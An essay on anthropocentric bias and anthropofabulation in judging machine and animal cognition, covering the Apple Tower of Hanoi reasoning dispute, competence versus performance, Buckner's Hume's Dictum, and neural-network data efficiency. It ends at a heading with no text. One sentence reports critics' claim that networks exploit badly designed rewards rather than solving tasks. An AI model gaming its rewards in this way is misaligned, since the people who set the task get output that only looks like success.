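# Anthropocentric bias and anthropofabulation in judging machine cognition

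## Performance, competence and the ways a verdict can go wrong

Anthropocentric bias, in the study of machine cognition, is the mistake of judging a machine by human standards without justifying their use. Anthropofabulation is a form of this bias in which the human standard is also inflated, so that the machine has to match an idealized person rather than an ordinary one. Both ideas come from research on animal minds, where psychologists have argued for decades over, for example, whether a chimpanzee understands what another chimpanzee can see. Since about 2020, philosophers and cognitive scientists have applied them to artificial neural networks, especially large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models now take many of the tests that people take, and whoever interprets the results has to decide what a pass or a fail shows about the ability each test is meant to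 measure.

In June 2025 two groups of readers drew opposite conclusions from the same failure. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had given puzzles to "reasoning models", which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Beyond a certain difficulty the models' accuracy collapsed. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Willison's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the models' reasoning effort rose with the difficulty of the puzzle up to a point and then fell, even though they had an adequate budget of tokens (the words and fragments of words that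 a model reads and writes). The researchers concluded, according to The Decoder's summary, that such systems mainly match patterns and do not think.

Opus and Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. At the sizes where Apple recorded failure, they wrote, a full list of moves was longer than the models could output. The models' answers even mentioned this limit, but the automatic scoring could not distinguish a failure of reasoning from a lack of room. The rebuttal is weak evidence, because the language model Claude 4 Opus wrote the text and Alex Lawsen later explained, as The Decoder reported, that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. But the explanation itself was a serious one, and Willison's own first impression was also that the puzzles can grow until even a reasoning model runs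 out of tokens.

VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* presented both sides of the dispute over the Apple result. Defenders of the result pointed out that, besides the collapse, the study had found that extra reasoning hurt performance on simple puzzles and helped on moderately difficult ones. A limit on output does not explain the harm on simple puzzles. The models' falling effort is harder to interpret. They might have reached the limit of their ability, or they might have stopped early because the full answer would not fit.

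### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To produce text, the program picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The same computation gives a probability to a whole string, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

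P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar without asking it questions, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied." If the grammatical string regularly has the higher probability across many such pairs, the model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement, even if it answers questions about grammar incorrectly.

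A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results, much as a person doing a long sum can refer back to figures on paper. Reasoning models are given extra training to work this way.

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers can isolate and show to carry out a particular computation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the induction head as the standard example. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again some pages later. One component has already marked the earlier "Lovelace" as the token that came after "Ada". A second component finds that mark and copies "Lovelace" forward as the likely continuation. To check that they have found a real circuit, researchers switch off everything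 outside it and see whether the model still performs the task. Such evidence matters in disputes like the one over Apple's puzzles, because researchers cannot tell from a score alone whether a model lacks a method or has one that something else blocked.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists describe the gap between a score and an ability with two terms that Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, competence and performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes competence in Chomsky's sense as a speaker-hearer's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance as the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, extends the terms to any system, with competence as what the system knows and performance as what it does. Native speakers of English sometimes say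 "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in sentences with nested clauses. They know how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses fit together, but their memory and attention fail them. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

Firestone's two cases from psychology show why the distinction between performance and competence is more than an excuse for failure. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern, but this could be because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they do not know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore designed a test that did not require hands, in which infants watched puppet shows where an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating object, which showed that they did know unsupported objects fall.

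The other case went the opposite way. Chimpanzees who grow up around people do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure strengthened the conclusion that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

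Anyone who doubts that a machine can know things will object to defining a language model's competence as knowledge, because that definition assumes what the distinction between performance and competence should help to find out. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the objection by leaving out the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A system doesn't need a mind or beliefs to be competent in this sense.

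An earlier version of the article, *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), had "ideal conditions" where the published article has "fair testing conditions". The change excludes success by luck. If the right answer to all forty questions on a yes-or-no test were "yes", the conditions would be ideal for a model that favours "yes" because the word is common in its training text, and it would get full marks without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf explain in a footnote that they mean to exclude this sort of luck. They write that conditions are fair when the mechanisms for the competence can operate without impediment from auxiliary factors, which are causes that are not part of the competence being tested.

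The footnote does not fully achieve its aim because it covers only impediments, while luck is a help. A fair test has to remove accidental help as well as accidental hindrance. Judging whether a test is fair also requires a prior view of what belongs to the competence and what is incidental to it. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, the two sides would need to agree on whether keeping a thousand moves in order is part of the ability to plan or clerical work that comes with the puzzle. Until they do, they can accept the same definition of competence and still disagree about the models.

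Someone can perform well without being competent, or be competent and perform badly, which psychologists call a double dissociation. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of one student who doesn't know the material but passes a test by cheating, and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety. A teacher who sees only the marks will misjudge both. To correct these mistakes, the teacher needs to retest the first student under supervision and the second in a calmer setting.

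### Two biases, and a claim about which one prevails

Each student corresponds to a bias. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a nonhuman system without sufficient evidence, and it tends to make people take the cheat's mark at face value. Anthropocentric bias is judging a nonhuman system by human standards without justifying their use, and it makes people too quick to fail the anxious student. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes the results as false positives (seeing abilities that are absent) and false negatives (overlooking real ones). Both biases are defined by a lack of justification, so comparing a model with people is not biased in itself, and neither is a sceptic who has ruled out the incidental causes of a failure.

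Millière and Rathkopf claim that research on language models leans heavily towards the second bias. They write that researchers in human psychology draw inferences about competence from both good and bad performance, while those studying language models only infer a lack of competence from bad performance. These researchers suspect that a model with a high score had memorized the answers, but don't question a low score in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is decent, a wish to keep anthropomorphism in check, but think that "fighting one bias by entrenching another won't foster impartiality".

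*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers a framework for testing, and where warranted rejecting, the inference from good linguistic output to human-like cognitive competence. The rationale is that systems that work very differently inside can produce the same output. This method is sound, and it would be part of a one-sided practice only if researchers scrutinized failures less closely than successes.

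Some researchers do look for other explanations when language models fail, and the best examples are in Millière and Rathkopf's own bibliography. Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Webb and two colleagues each argued that something incidental to the test had caused a reported weakness or made it look worse. Within days, critics made the same kind of argument about output limits in Apple's puzzles. People also sometimes infer competence from success. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds that claims that current models already amount to artificial general intelligence, or are creative in the way people are, rest on broad task performance and fluent style. The paper treats the flat dismissal of the same models as the same error in reverse. So the claim that people reason in "only one direction" is false if it means that nobody reasons the other way.

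In the more careful wording of 2024, researchers applied the distinction "almost exclusively" to discount success. That may well be right, but it is a claim about frequency, and neither version of the article supports it with a count. Firestone made a similar claim in 2020, that the distinction "almost never appears" in scientific comparisons of humans and machines, and he too supported it with examples. A proper check would take a sample of papers that report a failure by a language model and count how many of the research teams considered an incidental cause before concluding that an ability was missing. It would do the same for papers that report a success, and for studies of infants or animals. If researchers questioned failures about as often as successes, the claim would be wrong. The claim matters less than the article's emphasis suggests, since a reader who takes one failed test as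 proof of incompetence has made a mistake whatever other researchers do.

### Where the errors enter

To judge whether a machine has a capacity, an evaluator has to decide what would count as having it, then interpret the machine's failures, and then, if the machine succeeds, decide whether it matters how. Each step is prone to a different error.

Anthropofabulation is an error in setting the criterion. Buckner (2013) coined the word in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, which discusses whether animals can represent the mental states of others. He thought sceptics in that debate tied the definition of the ability to an exaggerated sense of what people typically do. In 2021 he extended the argument to deep neural networks, mostly ones that classify images or play games. He left out language, which he said needed an article or a book of its own. In the Tower of Hanoi case, someone would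 make this error by saying that a machine can reason only if it can write out tens of thousands of moves without a mistake, which hardly any person could do.

The error at the second step is auxiliary oversight, or overlooking the possibility that an auxiliary factor caused a failure. Apple's researchers made this error if the output limit stopped the models and they took the result for a limit on reasoning, but not if the models would have failed even without the output limit.

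The third error, mechanistic chauvinism, is treating a difference from the human strategy as proof that competence is missing. It is also relevant to the puzzles. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers who disagreed with Apple, pointed out that language models can solve problems by other methods, such as generating code. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. Whether a model that writes such a program has solved the puzzle depends on what the puzzle was meant to measure, but the fact that a person would move the disks one by one is not in itself a reason to reject the program.

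Millière and Rathkopf identified the second and third errors in the 2024 paper, written for a workshop on language models and cognition, and called them "Type-I" and "Type-II" anthropocentrism. In their March 2026 article in *Computational Linguistics*, they gave both errors descriptive names and changed the definition of Type-I. The 2024 definition was the assumption that failures "always indicate" a missing competence, which few researchers would defend if asked. The 2026 definition requires only that someone overlook another possible cause of a failure, which a careful researcher can do without holding any general view about machines.

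## Anthropofabulation: defining a capacity by an idealized human

Buckner developed the idea of anthropofabulation from a dispute over whether chimpanzees and other animals have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others mental states that can't be observed directly, such as seeing, wanting or believing. Premack and Woodruff raised the question about chimpanzees in 1978. By 2013, after three decades of experiments, the dispute had only deepened, and Buckner took this as a sign that the two sides disagreed about something other than the results.

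They largely agreed on the results. Chimpanzees had some success in responding to what another individual could see when the two were competing, but mostly failed when they had to cooperate, as when a chimpanzee has to beg for food from the one partner who can see it. Proponents counted the success in competition as a limited theory of mind. Call and Tomasello, for instance, recommended reading the term broadly, so that a chimpanzee could display the ability in situations natural to its species and lack it elsewhere.

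The sceptics, chiefly Penn and Povinelli, thought the same animals were only reading behaviour. A behaviour-reader learns that visible cues, such as the direction of a rival's gaze or body, predict what the rival will do next. It does not need to represent what the rival sees. They held that a real theory of mind had to let an animal reason about a mental state across very different situations, so a skill confined to competition did not qualify.

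Buckner thinks "theory of mind" is vague, with many borderline cases on which researchers don't agree. He doesn't think the dispute is only about words, because some definitions lead to more fruitful research than others. But more experiments can't end the dispute while each side judges the results by its own definition.

### Three forms of anthropocentrism

Povinelli had himself warned against using the human mind as the standard for all other minds, so the accusation that he did this needs explaining. Buckner responds by separating three biases that are all called anthropocentrism. Researchers show methodological anthropocentrism when they test animals on tasks at which people excel, or on tasks taken straight from human psychology, without considering the species' own abilities and way of life. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the view that animals are intelligent or interesting only if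 they behave as people do. Semantic anthropocentrism means making a vague psychological term precise by requiring human-level ability.

Buckner illustrates the semantic form with the word "bald", which is also vague. Someone who has just thought of Patrick Stewart will allow a bald head fewer hairs than someone who has just thought of Cher. The example moves the word's boundary without adding any information about hair. With a term from human psychology, the example that comes to mind is a person.

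A researcher can avoid one of these biases and still commit another. Povinelli urged psychologists to study chimpanzees for their own sake rather than as duller versions of people, so Buckner considers him free of methodological and evaluative anthropocentrism. But Buckner thinks Povinelli still defined theory of mind by what people can do.

Semantic anthropocentrism is not always a mistake. Some of the disputed terms come from human psychology, and Buckner allows that someone might make a principled case for defining them by ordinary human ability. That case is harder to make when the definition also exaggerates what people ordinarily do. Buckner calls this combination "anthropofabulation", from anthropocentrism and confabulation, the sincere invention of false memories or explanations.

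### How reliable a representation has to be

To make the dispute more exact, Penn and Povinelli used the notation "ms" for a state inside one animal that carries information about another's mental state. Their stopgap definition was that an ms state represents the other animal's state if the two vary together "in a generally reliable manner". Buckner objects that this wording is as vague as the term it was meant to clarify, because it doesn't specify how reliable the link must be or in how many kinds of situation it must hold.

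He therefore adds plus signs to the notation. Plain ms leaves the reliability vague, ms+ stands for the reliability of typical human performance, and ms++ stands for the highest range of human performance. Saying that only ms+ deserves the name "theory of mind" is semantic anthropocentrism, while reserving the name for ms++ is anthropofabulation.

Buckner gives two reasons why demanding perfect reliability can't remove the vagueness. First, most philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, so requiring perfection would rule out human representations too. The second reason comes from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how to detect a signal against a noisy background. An indicator of anger is right when it signals anger that is there (a hit) or gives no signal when there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it fails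 to signal anger that is there (a miss) or signals anger that isn't (a false alarm). A low-ranking animal that misses a dominant animal's anger may die, whereas a false alarm only makes it run needlessly, so an indicator that is often wrong can still serve the animal well.

In an invented example, the dominant animal is angry in 100 of 2,000 encounters (5%), a miss does 100 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1. The table compares a jumpy indicator with a careful one over these encounters.

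| | Jumpy indicator | Careful indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 5% |
| Misses | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,140 | 95 |
| Total cost | 500 + 1,140 = 1,640 | 3,000 + 95 = 3,095 |
| Cost per encounter | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| Encounters judged correctly | 43% | 94% |

The careful indicator is right more than twice as often as the jumpy one, yet the animal that relies on it loses almost twice as much. Even an animal that ran away from every encounter would do better than the careful one, since its 1,900 needless runs would give an average loss of 0.95 per encounter. A psychologist who measured only each indicator's correlation with anger would rank the careful one higher, because its correlation is about 0.51 and the jumpy one's is about 0.16. The psychologist might conclude that the jumpy animal can barely represent anger, when the animal is making a sensible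 trade-off between two kinds of error.

The example shows that a high error rate is poor evidence that a capacity is missing. It does not show that either animal represents anger, since both might be responding to bared teeth. Penn and Povinelli could accept every number in the table and still call the animals behaviour-readers.

If the standard can't be perfection, someone has to choose a lower one. According to Buckner, the sceptics chose theirs by pointing to a few experiments that they expected children to pass by about age five and animals to fail. Many of these experiments had not yet been done.

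### Povinelli's defence

In 2003, Tomasello and two colleagues accused Povinelli's group of treating theory of mind as all or nothing. Povinelli and Vonk replied that they had always thought of it as a matter of degree. They said that different species might represent different mental states and that the ability might consist of several skills that appear at different points in evolution and development.

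Buckner accepts the reply but finds it incomplete. Povinelli would credit an animal with a theory of mind even if it could represent what others see but nothing else about their minds, provided it did so robustly. But an ability can also vary in how reliably it works and in how many situations. Povinelli's standard made no allowance for this, so an animal that kept track of what others see only when competing with them would get no credit.

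Buckner also uses Povinelli's own concessions. Povinelli held that the ability to represent mental states abstractly is obvious in human behaviour. Yet he and Gallagher wrote in 2012 that people do not rely on it "most of the time" in everyday dealings with others, and in a 2011 book he wrote that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". By his own account, then, a theory of mind in his sense does not explain most human social life.

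These concessions strengthen the complaint about the definition, but they make Povinelli an awkward example of anthropofabulation, because he says that people seldom use the ability and so isn't exaggerating how often they use it. Penn and Povinelli even complained that psychologists had relied too much on people's intuitions about how their own minds work. Buckner grants in a footnote that they can't have accepted the flattering picture unknowingly, and says that their mistake was to keep using it as the definition of the genuine ability without asking whether they should. The exaggeration therefore does little to explain why Povinelli held his view, though it may do more to explain why other people found his definition natural.

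### Whether people overrate their own reasoning

Buckner says that people's tendency to exaggerate their own intelligence and rationality is as well established as their tendency to anthropomorphize. He cites, among other work, Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgments.

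In one of the experiments in the review, 52 passers-by in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows measured how accurate such explanations are. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee during the interview, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how much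 each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Because the factors varied between readers, the researchers could compare these reports with the real effects.

For intelligence, the readers' reports were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and real effects. Their reports on the other three ratings were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Another group of women, who never saw the file, said how such details would influence them. Their answers closely matched the readers' reports on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had applied common beliefs about what influences such judgments, as any outsider could, rather than looking into their own minds. Their reports were accurate when those beliefs were correct.

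Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, although they admitted that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't prove that people could never report accurately, for example if they were trained or were interrupted in the middle of a decision. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further. It called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the new data could be explained by demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest to participants which answer the researcher expects.

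Even if the findings stand, people can be wrong about how they reasoned without having reasoned badly. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. Most people did not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum until Maier, walking about the room, casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had got the idea. Some people solved the problem after seeing a useless hint first and then the swinging cord, and all of them credited the useless hint.

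Buckner also relies on evidence that people describe themselves and others differently. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), asked participants to explain, in their own words, their own behaviour and other people's. Some explanations of a deliberate action give the person's reasons, the beliefs and desires that led to the decision ("she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy"). Others give background causes such as personality or upbringing ("she is lazy"). Participants gave relatively more reasons for their own actions and more background causes for other people's. Across nine studies with over 1,300 participants, the difference had an effect size (d) of 0.69, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

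Buckner is not quite right to describe this work as a careful meta-analysis of "dozens of studies". The article reports six studies and pools them with three more from the same laboratory. It also mentions Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies, which tested the older claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. That meta-analysis found an average effect of about zero. The finding Buckner needs therefore comes from one research group, though it was consistent across the nine studies.

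It is also unclear how far the finding shows that people flatter themselves. Malle and colleagues leave open the possibility that people cite their own reasons more often because they remember them, in which case they would be reporting what an observer cannot see. Another of their results supports Buckner's view better. When they asked strangers to present someone in a positive light, the strangers gave almost as many reasons as people gave for themselves, and the effect size fell from 1.03 to 0.20. So observers can find reasons for other people's actions but don't usually make the effort. Buckner suggests that people may treat animals in the same way, as "others" driven by circumstances. This is plausible, but these studies compared only how people explain their own actions and those of other people.

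Buckner himself warns that psychologists have sometimes over-interpreted this literature. It gives good reason to check what people do before using them as a standard, but showing that a particular definition is inflated requires comparing it with measurements of ordinary people.

### Circular arguments, and a test for rival definitions

The sceptics defended their strict definition by arguing that the proponents' experiments could not, even in principle, distinguish a genuine theory of mind from something that merely looked like one, so the proponents' looser definition explained little. Buckner replies that this reasoning is circular, because the experiments miss the genuine ability only if "genuine" is already defined the sceptics' way.

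Under a broader definition, the same experiments count as evidence. Whiten, for example, proposed that an animal represents a mental state if it combines information from situations that look quite different into a single internal variable. Call and Tomasello argued that chimpanzees do this, because they take account of where the eyes point, which way the body faces, whether the line of gaze ends at a plausible target and what sort of barrier is in the way. Under this definition, the sceptics' criticism shows only that the experiments are consistent with scepticism.

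Buckner finds a similar pattern in the debate about metacognition, the ability to represent one's own mental states, such as being unsure. Carruthers argued that animals in metacognition experiments might be responding only to the relative strength of their beliefs, without representing that they have beliefs. He also conceded that the same simple mechanism could explain most of the evidence for metacognition in people. Buckner thinks Carruthers may be right about the mechanism and still wrong to conclude that the experiments provide no evidence of genuine metacognition, since that conclusion depends on an inflated definition of metacognition.

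The charge of circularity does not apply to a sceptic who shows that chimpanzees fail by the proponents' own definition. The experiments likewise support proponents only if readers accept their definition, which Buckner admits they rarely state. He does not claim that anthropofabulation always leads to a false verdict; a sceptic who commits it may be right about chimpanzees, but only by luck.

Buckner proposes choosing between definitions by comparing their scope and power, to avoid begging the question. Scope is the number of cases a term applies to, and power is how much the term helps to explain about those cases. A term with wider scope often has less power. "Animal" covers many more creatures than "mammal", but a biologist learns more about a creature from knowing that it is a mammal.

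A definition of theory of mind at the ms++ level has some power, because it cleanly separates people from chimpanzees. Penn and his colleagues argued that this level of ability lets people learn language, pass on a complex culture and engage in political intrigue. But the definition's scope is small, since by Povinelli's own account people seldom use the ability. The strict definition also forces everything animals do into the category of behaviour-reading, which is so loosely defined that it could explain almost any result after the fact.

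A looser definition suits other purposes better. A psychologist might want to study the tacit abilities that people mostly rely on in social life, or to find out whether domestication or large dominance hierarchies favour social understanding. Another might want a species in which to study human disorders. Buckner points out that proponents more often have aims like these than want to find out what makes people unique.

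There is no formula for weighing scope against power. Buckner grants that the answer depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Someone who studies human uniqueness can reasonably accept a narrow definition, but that doesn't mean colleagues who use a broader one for other purposes have failed to find a real theory of mind.

### Hume's Dictum

Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that any hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. He thought philosophers usually went wrong by assuming a "subtility and refinement of thought" beyond the reach of animals, and even of children and ordinary people. Buckner sees the same bias in rationalists such as Descartes, who credited people with elaborate powers of reason and regarded animals as machines.

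Hume began from operations that people and animals share, but it is disputed whether animals share our theory of mind. Buckner therefore applies the rule, which he calls Hume's Dictum, wherever a capacity could reasonably turn out to be shared. To decide what is reasonable, he starts from the descriptions that everyone who understands the term would accept. For theory of mind he suggests four: it lets its possessor predict or explain the behaviour of others, people are distinctively good at it, autistic people typically have difficulty with it, and it works by representing the mental states of others. He rules out definitions that grossly violate these descriptions. Some of the remaining definitions would include chimpanzees and others would not, and the Dictum is a rule for choosing between them. The fourth description contains most of the original dispute, since the two sides disagree about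 what counts as representing.

The Dictum first requires competence criteria that apply fairly to both people and animals. A competence criterion is the general ability a subject must have, by definition, to count as possessing a capacity, while a measure is how a particular experiment tests for that ability. For example, a sceptic's criterion might be a general ability to represent and respond to what others perceive, and the measure might be whether a chimpanzee begs from the person who can see it. Anthropofabulation in its pure form is a fault in the criterion, though it often becomes visible only when every measure derived from that criterion is too hard for ordinary people. For fairness, Buckner prefers measures that do not need language, such as how long a subject looks at something, unless language is part of the capacity under test. He also wants researchers to give animals, as far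 as they can, learning histories and support comparable to those of the human subjects.

The Dictum also requires equal scepticism towards both sides. In 2007, Boesch reviewed comparisons of apes and people and found that nearly every experiment on theory of mind favoured the people in some way. The chimpanzees lived in captivity, worked with experimenters of another species, had no parents nearby and handled unfamiliar materials, while the human subjects had none of these disadvantages. Anyone who assumes that people apply a powerful, general theory of mind in every situation will think these differences hardly matter.

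Research on episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, shows why evidence from humans deserves as much scepticism as evidence from animals. Some researchers hold that episodic memory involves consciously replaying the past, and they test for this by asking people whether they "remember" a fact or merely "know" it. Animals can't answer, but human answers are uncertain evidence of conscious replay, because people with certain memory disorders sincerely report remembering events that never happened. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same complaint about research on neural networks, where critics have examined the machines' performance much more closely than the human performance they compare it with.

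Finally, the Dictum requires that children and typical adults can meet the criterion, and this requirement is what makes an ms++ definition hard to defend. But Povinelli could exploit an ambiguity in "typical", which might refer to what people usually do or to what ordinary people can do when they need to. Most adults can work out what a mistaken friend believes, even if they go most days without doing so. If competence is the capacity to succeed under fair conditions, rarely using an ability does not mean that people lack it or that a criterion based on it is inflated. Buckner can still reply that such a criterion has little scope, but he would then be relying on the comparison of definitions and not on the Dictum alone.

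The reference to children raises the question of which age to use, which Buckner calls the stickiest in applying the rule. Animals will almost certainly meet a standard based on what a six-month-old can do, but no animal will ever meet one based on what a twenty-year-old can do. The ages at which people reach milestones also vary. Answers to the "remember or know" question do not become stable until late adolescence, and Boesch argued that the age at which children explicitly understand false beliefs depends heavily on their culture.

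Buckner thinks researchers have to decide case by case how old the human subjects should be. As a rule of thumb, he suggests using children too young to have had the kind of learning and culture that researchers could hardly reproduce for an animal. The older the human subjects, the more likely they are to do better because of their experience rather than a uniquely human mechanism. Experience may also explain a conflict between two studies of chimpanzees. Povinelli and Eddy reported in 1996 that their chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tests, but in 2008 Bulloch and colleagues reported that theirs had passed some of the same tests. Bulloch's team suspected that their animals had benefited from longer experience of working with people.

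This rule of thumb narrows the range of ages without determining a specific age. It also works badly for any ability that people acquire partly through culture. If children learn to understand false beliefs from the people around them, testing them before they have done so leaves out part of the ability the researchers wanted to compare.

Sceptics might also worry that the Dictum would stop them from studying exceptional human abilities. Buckner replies that they can invent new terms for these abilities or add modifiers to old ones, as he does with the plus signs. He compares this with chemistry, where the periodic table leaves room for an element's ions and isotopes without anyone having to decide which is the genuine substance. The Dictum still permits a criterion that ordinary people meet and every animal fails, and Buckner thinks it is partly an empirical question whether a definition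 at the ms+ level is a mistake.

### How the Dictum fits with Morgan's Canon

Comparative psychologists already had a well-known rule against the opposite bias, called Morgan's Canon. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the field, wrote that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, explains that Morgan had in mind a scale running from instinct through intelligence to reason. Some birds, for example, draw predators away from their nests by acting as if they had a broken wing. The Canon forbids psychologists to explain this display as reasoned deception if instinct can explain it. Morgan allowed the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability, a qualification that people who cite the Canon can easily miss.

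Many psychologists take the Canon to mean that they should assume the lower explanation until someone proves the higher one. That reading conflicts with Hume's Dictum, since an animal may have failed to prove the higher ability only because the tests used an inflated criterion. Buckner avoids the conflict by adopting a weaker reading, on which researchers should stay undecided when both explanations fit a result. Researchers then need the Dictum to define a capacity and the Canon to decide whether their results show it.

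Steward thinks that psychologists should give up the Canon, because it requires them to accept the lower explanation even when the evidence favours neither. She prefers a principle that Fitzpatrick calls evidentialism, which is to accept an explanation only when the evidence gives some reason to prefer it to its rivals, whether higher or lower. Buckner's weaker reading of the Canon is nearly the same principle, so his reconciliation works only because he has dropped the part of the Canon she objects to. This is not a problem for the Dictum, since Buckner is willing to replace the Canon with another principle.

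*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* rejects the assumption that each researcher should try to be neutral. It argues that comparative psychology gains most from competition between principles with opposite biases, so individual researchers may follow whichever principle fits their hunches about how the debate will end. This could work well for interpreting results, since each side has a motive to look for evidence the other would overlook. But the competition can produce a winner only if both sides are testing for the same ability, and in the dispute over theory of mind they had not agreed on what that ability was.

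## Four criticisms of neural networks, with people held to the same test

Deep neural networks consist of simple units arranged in layers, from five to hundreds. By about 2020 they could classify photographs as well as people can and beat the best human players at Go, but critics argued that they worked nothing like human minds. Buckner took up four criticisms from influential reviews by Lake and colleagues and by Marcus. According to the critics, the networks need too much data, misclassify images that would not fool a person, are impossible to interpret, and exploit badly designed rewards instead of solving the problem. Buckner replied by examining people as sceptically as the critics had examined the machines. He concluded that anthropofabulation had made people look better than they are in each comparison.

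### How much data people use

ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, contains 14 million photographs labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from over 160,000 recorded games between strong human players and then from more than 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many. Critics also point out that people can learn from a single example. An adult who sees one unfamiliar handwritten character can recognize it again and draw it stroke by stroke.

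Buckner argues that common sense undercounts the examples people learn from. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and each view could train the visual system separately, even though the session seems like one example. Studies of motion pictures suggest that human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from sleeping rats show activity that corresponds to maze routes the animals never took. With replay included, Buckner thinks the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

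At ten images a second, a child awake for twelve hours a day sees 14 million images, as many as ImageNet contains, in about a month. But successive glimpses of one toy are nearly identical, whereas ImageNet has an average of 700 different photographs per category. Anyone who counts glimpses and replays for people also has to count them for machines, which usually go through their training images many times. In Go, counting positions instead of games would raise both totals and leave the ratio at about 2,000 to one. The critics' case is less clear on labels. Nobody names everything a child glances at, but some newer networks also learn without labels, by predicting missing or future parts of their input.

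Buckner has a better reply to the criticism about learning from single examples. Adults can learn a new character from one example only after years of reading and writing other characters, yet critics object when a network does something similar after extensive training. The critics' rival models of this ability use Bayesian statistics and start with knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand. Buckner doubts that people inherit knowledge this specific, because the genome probably has room only for general rules about how to wire a brain. He argues that it isn't fair to count the difference against networks until researchers know how much experience adults bring to the task.

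But if nobody knows how many examples people need, we can't say that networks learn as efficiently as people either. A fairer comparison would give a network roughly the experience a child gets. Researchers have since trained networks on video from head cameras worn by infants and, in the BabyLM challenge, on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. If a network learns a skill from such material, that much experience is enough to learn it. A failure is harder to interpret, because children also touch things, move around and talk to people, and the recordings leave most of this out.

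The amount of data a system needed to learn is weak evidence of what it can do afterwards. Someone who took ten years to learn French, when others took two, still speaks French. If competence is the capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions, needing a lot of data counts against a network's competence only when the standard is learning quickly.

### Images that fool machines

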